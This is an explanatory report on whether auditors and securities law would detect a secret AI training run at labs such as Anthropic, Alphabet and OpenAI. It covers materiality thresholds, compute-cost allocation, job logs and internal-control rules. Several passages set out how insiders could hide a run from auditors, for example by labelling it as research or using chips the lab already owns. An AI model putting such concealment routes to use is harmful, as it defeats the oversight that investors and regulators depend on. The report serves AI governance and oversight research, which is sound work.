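The staff list circumstances that may make a small misstatement material. For instance, it might hide a change in a trend or a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, or turn a loss into a profit. It might affect an important part of the business, or the company's compliance with regulations or loan terms. It might increase managers' pay or conceal an unlawful transaction. The staff also ask whether accountants can measure the item precisely or have to estimate it.

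A billion-dollar error could easily turn a loss into a profit at a lab close to break-even. As a hypothetical example, if Anthropic had wrongly recorded a billion dollars of research computing as an asset in the first half of 2026, its $693 million operating loss would have become a profit of more than $200 million, even after six months of depreciation over five years. Investors would care about that change, so the auditor would not need a percentage threshold to judge the error material.

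However, the staff cite the FASB's view that the less precisely accountants can measure an item, the larger the deviation they may treat as immaterial. Labs have to estimate how to split the cost of shared chips between research and serving customers, so a hidden run that shifted a few hundred million dollars from one to the other might look like ordinary imprecision.

However, an error can be material without changing total profit. The staff's example is a company that overstates its revenue and expenses by the same amount. Its profit is correct, but its accounts are still materially misleading if the revenue error is large enough. Similarly, moving the cost of a training run from research to serving customers could be a material misstatement.

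The staff warn companies not to assume that small intentional misstatements are immaterial. Intent alone doesn't make an error material, but it can be strong evidence of materiality. Managers who deliberately adjust earnings by 3% presumably think investors will notice the difference.

This reasoning fits a hidden training run less well than ordinary accounting fraud. People who mislabel a training run want to keep the model secret and may not care about reported earnings. Their effort shows that they think the model is important, but it is weak evidence that $210 million under the wrong heading would matter to an investor reading Alphabet's income statement. An auditor who learned that the error was deliberate would still have to take it seriously, because it affects whether to trust anything else those managers say.

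The materiality factor that seems closest to this scenario applies only if there is a misstatement and it conceals an unlawful transaction. A secret run on the company's own chips may be neither unlawful nor a transaction in the accounting sense, although the insiders may be breaching their duties to the company. A forged invoice would be a much clearer case, partly because listed companies have separate duties to keep accurate books, and those duties have no materiality threshold.

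A secret model could be very important to investors without making any figure in the accounts wrong. News that insiders had built one might well move the share price, and the staff do tell auditors to take account of a large expected market reaction, but they mean the reaction to a known misstatement. They also say that the bulletin doesn't address whether events "may be material to investors for non-financial reasons".

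Someone also has to find a misstatement before anyone can weigh its circumstances. The PCAOB says it "ordinarily is not practical" to design tests for misstatements that are material only because of their nature. The FRC takes a similar position but adds that auditors should consider the nature of possible misstatements in the notes to the accounts when they plan their tests. If someone handed Alphabet's auditor proof of a mislabelled $210 million run, the auditor might decide that it was material, but would not have planned any tests to find it.

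### Lower thresholds for parts of a company

Auditors can set a lower threshold for a particular account when smaller errors in it would influence investors. The PCAOB's example is transactions with related parties, such as a company owned by a director, where a conflict of interest makes even small amounts sensitive. The FRC also mentions a pharmaceutical company's research and development costs, because readers of its accounts watch them closely.

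Computing costs at an AI lab seem like a good candidate for the same treatment. If auditors set a threshold of $20 million for them, they would check more invoices and look harder at how finance staff divide costs between research and customers. That would make them more likely to catch a run that somebody had mislabelled as customer work. They still would not get a list of models, because the lower threshold would apply to errors in total research costs.

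When a company has several locations or business units, the PCAOB also requires auditors to set the tolerable misstatement for each one below materiality for the whole group. Other audit firms often do some of this work, for example in other countries. The PCAOB's planning standard, *AS 2101*, requires the lead auditor to be involved in that work in proportion to the risk of material misstatement in those parts of the company.

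The auditor decides how much lower to set these thresholds. If Alphabet's auditor set the threshold for its AI research operations at a tenth of the $8 billion, it would be $800 million, still nearly four times the run's $210 million book cost.

#### Would DeepMind's own audit help?

A billion dollars could matter much more in a subsidiary's own audited accounts. UK law generally requires large companies to file audited accounts even if another company owns them, and Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI lab, operates partly through a UK company. The FRC ties materiality to the accounts being audited, so the UK company's auditor has to consider that company's size, not Alphabet's.

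If the subsidiary had revenue of $2 billion, a threshold of 0.5% to 1% would be $10 million to $20 million, compared with $8 billion for the group. A $210 million run would be more than ten times the subsidiary's threshold, so in principle the second audit should catch a run that is too small to be material to the group.

But this only helps if the run's cost is in the subsidiary's accounts. Other companies in the group probably own most of the chips that DeepMind's researchers use. If those companies don't charge the subsidiary for computing, its accounts will include researchers' salaries but very little about training runs. A run by another Alphabet company's researchers wouldn't appear in those accounts either, and there may be no second auditor in that case, because US law generally doesn't require a private subsidiary to have its own audit.

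If the group does charge the subsidiary, the run will produce an internal invoice that would not otherwise exist. Whoever prepares or accepts the invoice might ask what it was for. The subsidiary's auditor would probably check the charge against the agreement between the two companies. If the hours and the price were right, the auditor would have nothing to correct.

The charge might not stand out in the subsidiary's profit either. DeepMind's UK company has earned its revenue mainly by selling research to the rest of the group, and such companies often charge their costs plus a fixed margin. An extra $210 million of computing would then raise its revenue by slightly more than $210 million, and both the charge and the revenue would disappear when Alphabet combined the accounts of all its companies. UK rules also generally let a wholly owned subsidiary leave dealings with its parent out of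 the notes to its accounts, so an outside reader might not see the charge.

On balance, a separate audit of the subsidiary makes it more likely that someone would catch mislabelled or invented charges between Alphabet companies. It does little to expose a training run on chips that another part of the group owns and doesn't bill for.

### A large amount with no error in it

Anthropic's computing costs in 2025 were $7.33 billion, more than 50 times the highest materiality threshold that its expenses would suggest. An auditor of a lab like this could hardly avoid testing these costs, and would probably compare large invoices with contracts, ask providers to confirm what they had billed, and check that the capacity had arrived in the right year.

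Suppose a billion dollars of that computing had gone into a hidden run and been correctly recorded as research. None of these tests would find an error, even if the auditor cut the threshold from $100 million to $1 million and checked many more invoices.

The size of the cost matters if someone has mislabelled it or invented an invoice. At Anthropic in 2025, an error of $600 million to $1 billion would have been far above the materiality threshold, and in an account that the auditor was bound to examine. Alphabet owns many of its chips, so the same misconduct there might involve a smaller error, and the threshold might be many times higher. Anthropic's auditor would therefore have a much better chance of finding the misconduct, even though Alphabet has far more chips on which someone could hide a run.

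When auditors give an opinion on a listed company's internal controls, the PCAOB has them use the same materiality threshold as for the accounts. A weakness in controls counts as serious if it could plausibly let a material misstatement through. A lab could therefore allow one person to start an enormous training run without telling anyone, and this would not count as a serious weakness as long as the cost of the chips was still recorded on the right line of the accounts.

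## Do auditors test what money was spent on, or only how much?

Auditors do test what a company spent its money on, but usually only far enough to establish what kind of thing it bought and how to classify the cost. If a lab pays for chips, the auditor checks that it got chips. A lab also has to divide its computing costs between customers and research, and the routine procedure for checking that division goes further, because the auditor has to look at what the machines were doing.

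### Auditing a chip purchase

Suppose a public parent spends $4 billion on 100,000 AI chips, including their share of the servers and network. Auditors don't check every invoice, so the auditor first has to decide whether to examine this purchase. In monetary-unit sampling, a common method, every dollar of spending has the same chance of selection, so large invoices are more likely to be picked. An auditor who expects no errors, and wants to be 95% sure of catching a total error as big as the tolerable misstatement, divides the tolerable misstatement by about three, splits the spending into slices of that size, and picks one dollar from each.

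For Alphabet's roughly $91 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, an illustrative tolerable misstatement of $5 billion would have the auditor divide the spending into slices of $1.67 billion and sample one dollar from each, which selects about 55 items. A $1 billion invoice would have a 60% chance of selection, and any invoice above $1.67 billion would certainly be selected. At a lab with a tolerable misstatement of $50 million, the slices would be about $17 million, so the sample would include every cloud bill above that size. Auditors take smaller samples when they have tested a company's controls and found them sound, but an auditor of a lab would still be unlikely to miss a billion-dollar bill.

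Once the auditor has picked the $4 billion purchase, the work goes roughly like this.

- *Contract.* The auditor reads it for the price, the quantity and the delivery terms. This bears on the amount, and on whether the company owns what it paid for.
- *Approval.* The auditor checks that someone with the authority to spend $4 billion agreed to the purchase. The approval file may include a business case that mentions training models. That is a plan for equipment the company will keep for five years or so, written before anyone chose the jobs.
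- *Invoice.* The auditor compares it with the contract and the bank payment. This tests the amount.
- *Proof of delivery.* Shipping documents and signed receipts are evidence that the chips exist, and that the company recorded them in the right year.
- *Physical inspection.* The auditor may visit the data centre, pick serial numbers from the asset register and find those machines in the racks. Picking machines from the racks and looking for them in the register tests whether the register is complete. A visitor can see that a chip is installed and running, but can't see what it is computing.
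- *Supplier confirmation.* The supplier confirms what it shipped, what the buyer owes and whether there are side agreements. It often has no idea what the chips do after delivery.
- *Classification.* The auditor checks that the company recorded the chips as equipment instead of an immediate expense.
- *Useful life.* The auditor judges whether the period over which the company spreads the cost is reasonable.

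The first seven steps test amount, existence and authorisation, and the auditor learns almost nothing from them about use. Useful life is a slight exception. Companies disagree about it. In 2025 Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half. On a $4 billion purchase, using five years instead of five and a half adds about $73 million of depreciation a year. Accounting Today's *AI is changing infrastructure economics and accounting models* notes that these judgements matter more as companies own more of their AI hardware.

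A company might justify a long useful life for its chips by saying that older ones move from training to lighter work. The auditor could then ask for records of how the older chips are used, but would be checking whether they are still useful. A hidden training run on them would count as evidence that they are.

### Auditing a cloud bill

An auditor checking a cloud bill doesn't visit the racks, because the provider owns them, but must make two judgements about how the computing was used. Here is how an auditor might handle a $300 million bill for a quarter's computing.

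| Step | What the auditor does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Reads the hourly price, the minimum spend and the term | Amount |
| Approval | Checks who signed the contract and who approved payment | Authorisation of the purchase |
| Bill | Multiplies hours by price and traces the payment | Amount |
| Delivery | Checks when the provider made the capacity available | Existence, and the right period |
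| Confirmation | Asks the provider what it supplied and what the lab still owes | Existence and amount |
| Lease or service | Judges whether the lab controls particular machines | Who has the right to decide the use |
| Customers or research | Checks how the lab divided the hours | Actual use, by broad category |

A contract for servers can be a lease only if the customer has the right to direct their use. An auditor can settle that condition by reading the contract to see who may choose the jobs, and doesn't need to know which jobs the lab chose.

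A lab will typically download its bill or usage report from the provider's website and pass the file to its auditors. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors also have to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company passes on from outside sources (PCAOB, 2025). They have to understand where the file came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, and then do some testing. This should make it harder to pass off an edited usage report as the provider's own, starting with the audits of 2026 accounts. It doesn't help with misleading project names that the lab's staff typed into the provider's system, because the provider's own copy of the bill has the same names on it.

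### When auditors have to ask why a company made a deal

To address the risk that managers override controls, the PCAOB requires auditors in every audit to examine journal entries, review accounting estimates for bias, and evaluate the business purpose of significant unusual transactions. Evaluating business purpose is where auditors most directly have to ask why a company did something.

The PCAOB defines significant unusual transactions as significant ones that fall outside the company's normal business or look unusual because of their timing, size or nature. A supermarket chain that spent a billion dollars on AI chips would meet this definition. But buying computing is normal business for an AI lab, so the auditor probably would not start the procedure for unusual transactions.

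If the auditor did examine a contract, perhaps because it was very large and the lab had signed it with an unfamiliar provider just before year end, they would compare the documents with what managers said about the deal. They would also check that the approvals followed company policy and consider whether the other party could afford to meet its obligations. They would then look for features such as needless complexity, undisclosed related parties, a lack of commercial substance, or managers who seem to care more about the accounting treatment than the deal.

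A real purchase of computing from a real supplier at a market price has none of these features. The managers would explain that the lab needs more capacity to train models, which is a good commercial reason and is true whether or not some of the capacity later goes to a secret model. The auditor has to decide whether the deal is a device for falsifying the accounts or hiding a theft. The PCAOB's *Consideration of Fraud in Financial Statement Audit* explains that the regulator wrote its rules on unusual and related-party transactions because many accounting frauds had involved them.

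The procedure would be much more useful against insiders who needed a new contract for computing capacity and didn't want it to look like the lab's own. If they bought the capacity through a shell company or an intermediary with no other customers, the deal would have several of the features on the PCAOB's list. Insiders who already control the lab's chips wouldn't need such a deal.

#### Deals with related parties

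Under AS 2410, the PCAOB's standard on related parties, auditors must ask managers why the company dealt with a related party, such as a director or a major shareholder, instead of an unrelated one. If the accounts have to disclose the transaction, auditors also read the documents, check the approvals and see whether the evidence fits the stated reason.

Labs buy a lot of their computing from their own investors. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing, resell Claude and compete with it. According to capefearadvisors, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, went to Microsoft. US accounting rules treat an investor as a related party if it holds more than 10% of the votes or can significantly influence the company's management. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring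 in October 2025, so it very likely qualifies.

An auditor of OpenAI would therefore have to ask why it buys from Microsoft and on what terms, because an influential shareholder might overcharge the company or help it make its results look better than they are. If the price is fair, "Microsoft had the capacity" is an adequate answer, and OpenAI can give it without saying what it ran.

#### Journal entries

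Journal entries are the lines that accountants add to the ledger. Managers can misuse them to change results without creating a false invoice, as WorldCom's managers did when they recorded operating costs as assets. The PCAOB tells auditors to test a selection of entries and to look for features such as a seldom-used account, a person who doesn't normally make entries, little or no explanation for an entry at the end of a period, and round numbers. Auditors must also ask the people who prepare the accounts whether they have seen anything unusual.

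If an insider asked the finance team to move $600 million of training costs into the cost of a new data centre, the entry could have several of these characteristics, and testing might well expose it. But starting a training run on chips the lab already pays for creates no entry. The run affects the ledger only through the regular monthly entry that divides computing costs, which the same people make in the same accounts each time.

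### Dividing computing between customers and research

The division of computing costs is the strongest test of what money was spent on in an ordinary audit of a lab. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic divides these costs among cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. Research includes training, experiments and any internal use of Claude, so if a lab divided its costs this way and insiders began using a secret model at work, the cost of running it would also be recorded as research.

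The division of computing costs between headings has to be fairly precise. By the rules of thumb, materiality for Anthropic in the first half of 2026 would be $81 million to $163 million, or 0.9% to 1.8% of its $8.95 billion computing bill. If finance staff put 2% of that bill under the wrong heading, the error could be material.

The evidence comes mostly from the lab's own usage records. Under the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, an auditor who relies on information produced by the company must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. The Federal Register (2024) notice of recent changes to the standard adds that the level of detail affects how relevant the evidence is. A spreadsheet entry of "research, 73%" would be poor evidence by itself, so the auditor would want records of individual jobs.

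Imagine a lab with a million chips and a quarter of 90 days. A thorough test might go like this:

1. The auditor works out how many hours the lab had. A million chips for 90 days is 2.16 billion accelerator-hours. The number of chips can come from the asset register, the leases and the providers' confirmations, so the auditor doesn't have to take the researchers' word for it.
2. The auditor compares this with the log. The hours in the log, plus idle time and repairs, should come to 2.16 billion.
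3. The auditor picks some of the logged hours and checks their labels against other evidence, such as which team submitted the job and whether the machine was answering customers' requests.
4. The auditor recalculates the percentages and applies them to the bill.

If a hidden run used 100,000 of the chips for the whole quarter, it would account for 216 million accelerator-hours, a tenth of the total. What the auditor would see depends on how the run appears in the log.

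#### If the hours are missing from the log

The second step would leave 216 million hours unexplained, which cost $540 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour. If finance staff spread those hours in proportion to the rest, and a quarter of the lab's computing serves customers, they would overstate the cost of revenue by $135 million. The auditor would have a reason to pursue that error unrelated to secret models.

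The gap would also be hard to explain as idle time. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and such a lab would not normally leave a tenth of its chips unused. Large clusters do lose time to failures, maintenance and waiting between jobs, so an auditor would expect some gap. But the auditor might accept a vague explanation such as "testing". If testing counts as research, that explanation would put the $540 million under the correct heading, and the auditor might reasonably stop there.

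#### If the log shows the hours as customer work

In this case the auditor can check the log independently, against billing records. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, a small unit of the text a model reads or writes, so the auditor can use those records to estimate how many chip-hours the models' work for them should have taken. In the example, customers account for 540 million hours, and the hidden run would raise this to 756 million, 40% more, with no matching rise in sales.

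The estimate would be rough because some customers pay a fixed monthly price, free users pay nothing, and the computing needed per token changes as models improve. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost of each task by about 40%. Still, an auditor who used monthly figures for each model would have a good chance of noticing an extra 216 million hours.

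#### If the log shows the hours as research

Here the auditor would probably come across the hidden run and still find nothing wrong. If the run used a tenth of the 2.16 billion accelerator-hours and the auditor picked 25 of those hours at random, the chance that at least one belonged to the run would be 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. If the auditor instead examined the largest jobs, the run would be near the top of the list.

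The auditor would then check whether the hours were correctly labeled as research. They were, because a research team submitted the job, it trained a model, and the machines served no customers. Research also has no equivalent of billed tokens that the auditor could compare the hours with.

An auditor might still become curious. *AS 2110*, the PCAOB's standard on assessing risk, requires auditors to understand a company's objectives and strategies. The PCAOB also mentions reading board minutes as a way to find unusual transactions. If the minutes listed the large training runs the board had discussed, and one of the auditor's 25 hours came from a run as big as any of those but missing from the minutes, the auditor's files would already contain the evidence of secrecy. No standard specifically requires the auditor to compare the minutes with the hours. An auditor who did and asked about the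 missing run might be told that the board doesn't hear about every run, which would be true at many labs.

Auditors can also test the controls over the log instead of the log itself. They would check who can submit jobs, who can change labels, and whether anyone outside the research team reviews the changes. If researchers could relabel their own jobs without review, the lab might have to fix this, which would make later mislabelling harder. The review would cover whether jobs went into the right category, and a control that correctly separated research from customer work would be enough for the accounts.

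The PCAOB also requires auditors to check for bias by comparing the previous year's significant estimates with what happened. If a lab had used a few sample weeks to estimate how its computing costs split between research and serving customers, an auditor could compare that estimate with the full year's logs. The auditor would mainly be looking for signs that managers had skewed the estimate in their favor, for example to make serving customers look cheaper. A training run that displaced other research would not create this kind of bias.

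### Data-centre vehicles

Auditors have to ask much harder questions about purpose when a company builds a data centre through a separate legal entity. Companies sometimes set up these entities with outside investors so that the entity owns the building and owes the debt. The company's auditor then has to decide whether the entity belongs on the company's balance sheet.

The best-known example is Hyperion, Meta's data-centre campus in Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of a joint venture to develop the campus, while Meta would manage construction and look after the property. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) put the development costs at about $27 billion. The holding company for Blue Owl's share sold $27.3 billion of bonds, a record at the time, according to Slashdot's *Meta Auditor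 EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, which excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* article.

US accounting rules call an entity like this a variable interest entity. Counting votes doesn't show who controls it, so accountants look for a "primary beneficiary", a company that has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and also stands to bear its significant losses or receive its significant benefits. That company must include the entity's assets and debts in its own accounts. Meta concluded that it wasn't the primary beneficiary, so the venture's assets and debts stayed off its balance sheet.

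As reported, Meta's auditor, EY, marked the venture as a critical audit matter. *Beyond the hype* (Deep Quarry and McKenna, 2026) reproduces the passage from EY's opinion. EY wrote that the audit was especially challenging because it took judgement to identify the venture's most important activities "based on the purpose and design of the entity", and to assess whether Meta had the power to direct them.

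The *Wall Street Journal*'s description of this as a "red flag" is more debatable. A critical audit matter is one involving material accounts or disclosures that required especially difficult judgement and that the auditor discussed, or had to discuss, with the audit committee. EY accepted Meta's treatment. Deep Quarry and McKenna, who write newsletters on financial reporting, say most such matters only mark complicated areas, though they think this one deserved investors' attention because it was new and concerned an unusual deal. They take no position on whether Meta's accounting was right. The *Journal*'s columnist had earlier called some of the assumptions behind the accounting implausible because the builders had tailored the site so closely to Meta.

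In December 2025 a member of the SEC's accounting staff told a conference that companies need to evaluate carefully who holds the power and the economic interest in AI data-centre entities. Meta (2026) has since announced a similar venture with the asset manager BlackRock to develop and own a campus in El Paso, Texas.

EY had to study why the Louisiana venture existed and who controlled it, and describe that work in public, because the answer could move billions of dollars of debt onto Meta's balance sheet. It had no comparable reason to ask about a training run, because the answer usually wouldn't change the balance sheet, even though a run could matter more to the world than who owns a building. The shared $27 billion cost covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips. An auditor could understand every contract in the venture without learning anything about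 the models Meta trains there.

### Could an auditor follow the trail?

One could argue that the split between customers and research gives auditors what they need. A lab has to keep records of what its chips did that can support a figure to within a percentage point or two, and auditors have to test those records. SEC staff stress that auditors' responsibilities for fraud come from many standards, not only the one with fraud in its title. On this view, an inquisitive auditor with access to these records would have a reasonable chance of spotting a very large run that nobody could explain.

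The opposing view is that auditors lack both the skills and the mandate to check what money was spent on. The skills are the smaller problem. Auditors already bring in IT specialists to extract electronic records, and it isn't especially hard to tell a machine that serves customers from one that trains a model. Telling an approved training run from a secret one would take people who can interpret code, training data and model sizes, but accounting firms could hire them. Brundage and colleagues, who propose a separate kind of audit for AI developers, call for deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that auditing organisations team up where one of them lacks it.

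Auditors also may not do even the basic tests well. About 17% of the deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors identified in their 2021 and 2022 inspections involved too little testing of the accuracy and completeness of data, including data the company produced, or of the controls over that data. The inspections covered all kinds of companies, and inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate at any particular firm. But usage logs at a fast-growing lab are probably harder to test than the invoices and shipping documents that most auditors are used to.

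The auditor's mandate matters more, because it allows extra time on the log only while there is doubt about which heading a cost belongs under. Once the evidence shows that a block of hours was research, that doubt is gone. The auditor could still ask who approved the run and whether the board knew, and some would, but out of curiosity or a more general suspicion of the managers. If the head of research replied that the project was confidential, the audit of the computing costs could still finish without a fuller answer.

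## What must a listed company do that a private lab need not?

A listed company must publish audited accounts, keep accurate records of even small amounts and report on its own controls, and an executive who lies to the company's auditor may be breaking federal law. A private lab owes most of its duties to investors and lenders, under contracts it negotiated with them. At either kind of company, if the head of research tells an auditor that a large training run is confidential, the auditor can accept that answer or press further.

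OpenAI is still private. Anthropic is newly listed, as is SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that listed many years ago.

### Who asks for the audit

US law generally doesn't require a private company to hire an auditor, but investors and banks do as a condition of funding. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) lists technology firms, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds among the company's backers. Investors like these can insist on audited accounts and, in principle, on a list of training runs.

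The US venture capital industry's template contract gives large investors in a private company yearly accounts, a budget, and the right to inspect its records and question its officers. But the company can withhold anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret, and an unreleased AI model would be an obvious candidate.

OpenAI has audited accounts for 2025, but the public has seen their contents only through Ed Zitron's reporting, which the *Financial Times* verified, according to capefearadvisors. Marketplace notes that companies like staying private partly because they don't have to keep reporting to shareholders.

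Federal securities law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts every year, and the auditor must follow the PCAOB's standards. Auditors of private companies normally follow the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own body. Both sets of standards require similar work on the accounts, but oversight of the auditors differs more. The PCAOB inspects a sample of each firm's audits of listed companies and can punish firms for bad ones, while private-company audits are mostly reviewed by other accounting firms.

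A lab that plans to list has to switch auditing standards early, because its prospectus must contain accounts audited under the PCAOB's rules. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had given the SEC a confidential draft, so its auditor has probably already done this work. According to Financial Express, the company said that it hadn't settled on a date and that some of its plans, which it didn't specify, were "likely easier as a private company". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out listing in 2026, citing the work required on safety and alignment.

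The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, covers companies that have filed publicly for a listing. The SEC doesn't count a confidential draft registration statement as a filing, so submitting one doesn't bring a company under the Act. Anthropic announced its confidential draft on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and filed publicly on 26 October. Between those dates the Act didn't cover Anthropic, and it doesn't yet cover OpenAI, which has submitted a confidential draft but hasn't filed publicly.

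SEC staff also review a company's draft prospectus before it lists, a check that a private lab avoids. They may ask the company to explain its accounting policies or support its claims. National Law Review compared the versions of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the categories in the table of contractual obligations changed between June and October. The first draft listed property leases, equipment leases and non-cancellable purchases, while the public version listed operating leases, finance leases and purchase commitments. SEC staff may have prompted the change, but companies also revise drafts on their own. Either way, the change affected how the commitments to pay for computing were classified, not whether the prospectus explained what the computing was for.

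### When the duty to report on controls begins

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in its June listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). With that listing, xAI had gone from an independent private lab to part of a listed company in about four months.

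Section 404(a) of Sarbanes-Oxley requires management to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. Section 404(b) requires the external auditor to give its own opinion on the same question. The SEC exempts newly listed companies from both requirements until their second annual report, so neither company has to report on its controls straight away.

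For Anthropic the dates work out like this:

1. *November 2026.* Anthropic lists. The duty to keep accurate books begins.
2. *By the end of March 2027.* It publishes its first annual report, for 2026. The accounts in it are audited, but neither management nor the auditor has to report on controls. The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the report, including that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about any fraud, however small, by managers or employees with a significant role in the controls.
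3. *By the end of February 2028.* It publishes its second annual report, for 2027. This one must contain management's assessment and the auditor's opinion, both as of 31 December 2027.

SpaceX would follow the same timetable if its financial year also ends in December. These dates are based on the rules in force at the end of 2025, when the SEC was considering longer relief for new listings.

Many newly listed companies can go without the auditor's opinion on controls for up to five years, but this exemption for "emerging growth companies" requires annual revenue below $1.235 billion at the time of listing. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was almost four times that. It left the emerging-growth box unticked on the cover of its prospectus, including in the third amendment, Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, filed two days before trading began. It did tick the box for "non-accelerated filer", a status that also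 exempts a company from the auditor's opinion. But that status applies to a company with no trading history, and Anthropic should lose it at the end of 2027 because of its size.

More than a year passes between the listing and the first outside opinion on whether the company's controls work. If insiders started a hidden run in December 2026, it would probably be over before the auditor had to give that opinion. Private labs' auditors do not give such an opinion at all. They look at controls to plan the audit, and must write to the directors about any serious weaknesses they come across.

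Fast-growing companies often have weak controls when they list. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to labs, disclosed in its 2025 prospectus that it had too few qualified finance staff, too little separation of duties, and weak controls over the software behind its accounts. None of this suggested concealment, but similar weaknesses at an AI lab could affect the usage records that finance staff use to divide computing costs.

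| | Private lab (OpenAI) | Newly listed (Anthropic, SpaceX) | Public parent (Alphabet, Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who requires the audit | Investors and lenders | Federal law | Federal law |
| Auditing standards | AICPA, or PCAOB when preparing to list | PCAOB | PCAOB |
| Who can read the accounts | Investors and lenders | Anyone | Anyone |
| Management's report on controls | Not required | From the second annual report | Every year |
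| Auditor's opinion on controls | Not required | From the second annual report | Every year |
| Books-and-records law | Doesn't apply | Applies from listing | Applies |
| Auditor's duty to alert the SEC | None | Yes | Yes |

Public companies that own AI labs have had all of these duties for years, though the higher materiality threshold at a company like Alphabet weakens some of them. A company that buys a lab can leave it out of its controls report for up to a year, because SEC staff accept that assessing a new subsidiary's controls takes time.

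#### What the opinion on controls adds

The SEC's definition of internal control over financial reporting includes preventing or promptly detecting "unauthorized acquisition, use or disposition" of the company's assets. If insiders used a billion dollars of chips to train a model nobody had approved, that sounds like unauthorised use.

The definition covers unauthorised use only if it could have a material effect on the financial statements. When a hidden run takes chips from other research, every figure in the accounts stays the same, so the control that failed to stop it is arguably outside the definition. One could reply that an effect on the accounts includes leaving out something the notes should have mentioned. A lab's auditor might accept that if the notes described how the lab approves training runs, but otherwise the argument is weak.

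The auditor's opinion on internal controls should make some kinds of hidden run harder. From the 2027 accounts onwards, Anthropic's auditor will have to check that the controls over how computing costs are divided work, whereas a private lab's auditor can skip this and test the figures directly. Someone outside the research teams will probably have to review regularly who can change the labels on jobs. That review would mainly catch research relabelled as customer work, or the reverse.

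### Accurate books, whatever the amount

Materiality excuses small errors in the accounts, but not false records at a listed company. Congress passed the books-and-records law in 1977 as part of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, after hundreds of companies admitted to bribes and other questionable payments, many hidden by false entries. The law is now section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act and has two parts.

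The first half requires a company to keep books, records and accounts that "in reasonable detail, accurately and fairly reflect" its transactions and the disposition of its assets. The second requires a system of internal accounting controls that gives reasonable assurance of four things:

- transactions follow management's general or specific authorisation
- the company records them well enough to prepare its accounts and keep track of its assets
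- access to assets is only "in accordance with management's general or specific authorization"
- staff compare the recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals and deal with any differences

"Reasonable" here means the level that would satisfy prudent officials in conducting their own affairs. Neither half of the law mentions materiality. The SEC used the law against the German company Siemens for recording bribes as ordinary business costs.

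The law covers false records that an audit of Alphabet would ignore. If someone at Alphabet knowingly recorded a hidden run with a book cost of $210 million under the cost of serving customers, the amount would be far below Alphabet's likely materiality threshold, but the record would still be false and that person could face prosecution. The law defines records to include correspondence, discs and "transcribed information of any type", so a job log that finance staff use to divide costs is very likely a record too.

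What the law requires is much less clear when the ledger records a cost only as "research" and the money was in fact spent on research. A prudent official spending a billion dollars of their own money would presumably want to know which project it went on, which is a fair argument for requiring more detail. But the law requires the books to reflect transactions and dispositions of assets, and starting a job on chips the lab already rents may be neither.

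Courts have generally held that shareholders can't sue under this section of the law, so enforcement depends on the SEC and federal prosecutors, who first have to learn that a record is false.

A private lab has no equivalent federal duty, but tax law can require it to report some similar information. A US company claiming the research tax credit can include what it pays to use someone else's computers, and it must link its costs to the particular products or processes it was trying to improve. For tax years beginning in 2026, larger claimants must list their biggest products or processes on the form, up to 50, until the list covers 80% of their research costs. That is more than any accounting rule requires. However, a single entry can be as broad as a family of models, nobody outside the tax authority normally sees the form, and a lab doesn't have to claim the credit.

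### Is computing an asset?

The law's rule on access to assets seems to be the most direct way to cover a hidden run. If accelerator-hours are assets and management didn't authorise their use for this model, a listed lab that let it happen had inadequate controls, even if its accounts were accurate. Two cases from the summer of 2024 support opposite conclusions on this.

In June 2024 the SEC settled with R.R. Donnelley, a printing and marketing company, over a network breach in late 2021. Staff had been slow to act on security alerts, and hackers took about 70 gigabytes of data, some of it belonging to clients. The SEC treated the company's computer systems and networks as assets, and found that its controls didn't give reasonable assurance that only people with management's authorisation could get into them. Donnelley paid about $2.1 million without admitting or denying the findings.

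Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accepted that computer systems are company property, but argued that accounting controls are about transactions in assets, such as selling goods or paying out cash, and that a computer system only processes such transactions. They thought the SEC was using an accounting law to punish poor cybersecurity.

A federal judge in New York, Paul Engelmayer, took a similar view a month later. The SEC had sued SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had secretly altered to get into its customers' networks. The SEC argued that the company's source code and other software were assets, and that weak passwords and access rules therefore broke the law on accounting controls. The judge dismissed this claim, reading "internal accounting controls" as the controls a company uses to record and reconcile its finances.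 He pointed out that the SEC's reading would let it regulate things like the padlocks on storage sheds. He let part of the fraud case continue, over SolarWinds's public statements about its security.

The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, with prejudice, so it can't bring the case again. It said the decision was discretionary and didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. By then the SEC had a new chairman, and Peirce and Uyeda were in the majority. No appeal court ruled on the question. The judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, but the SEC seems unlikely to test the wider reading again soon.

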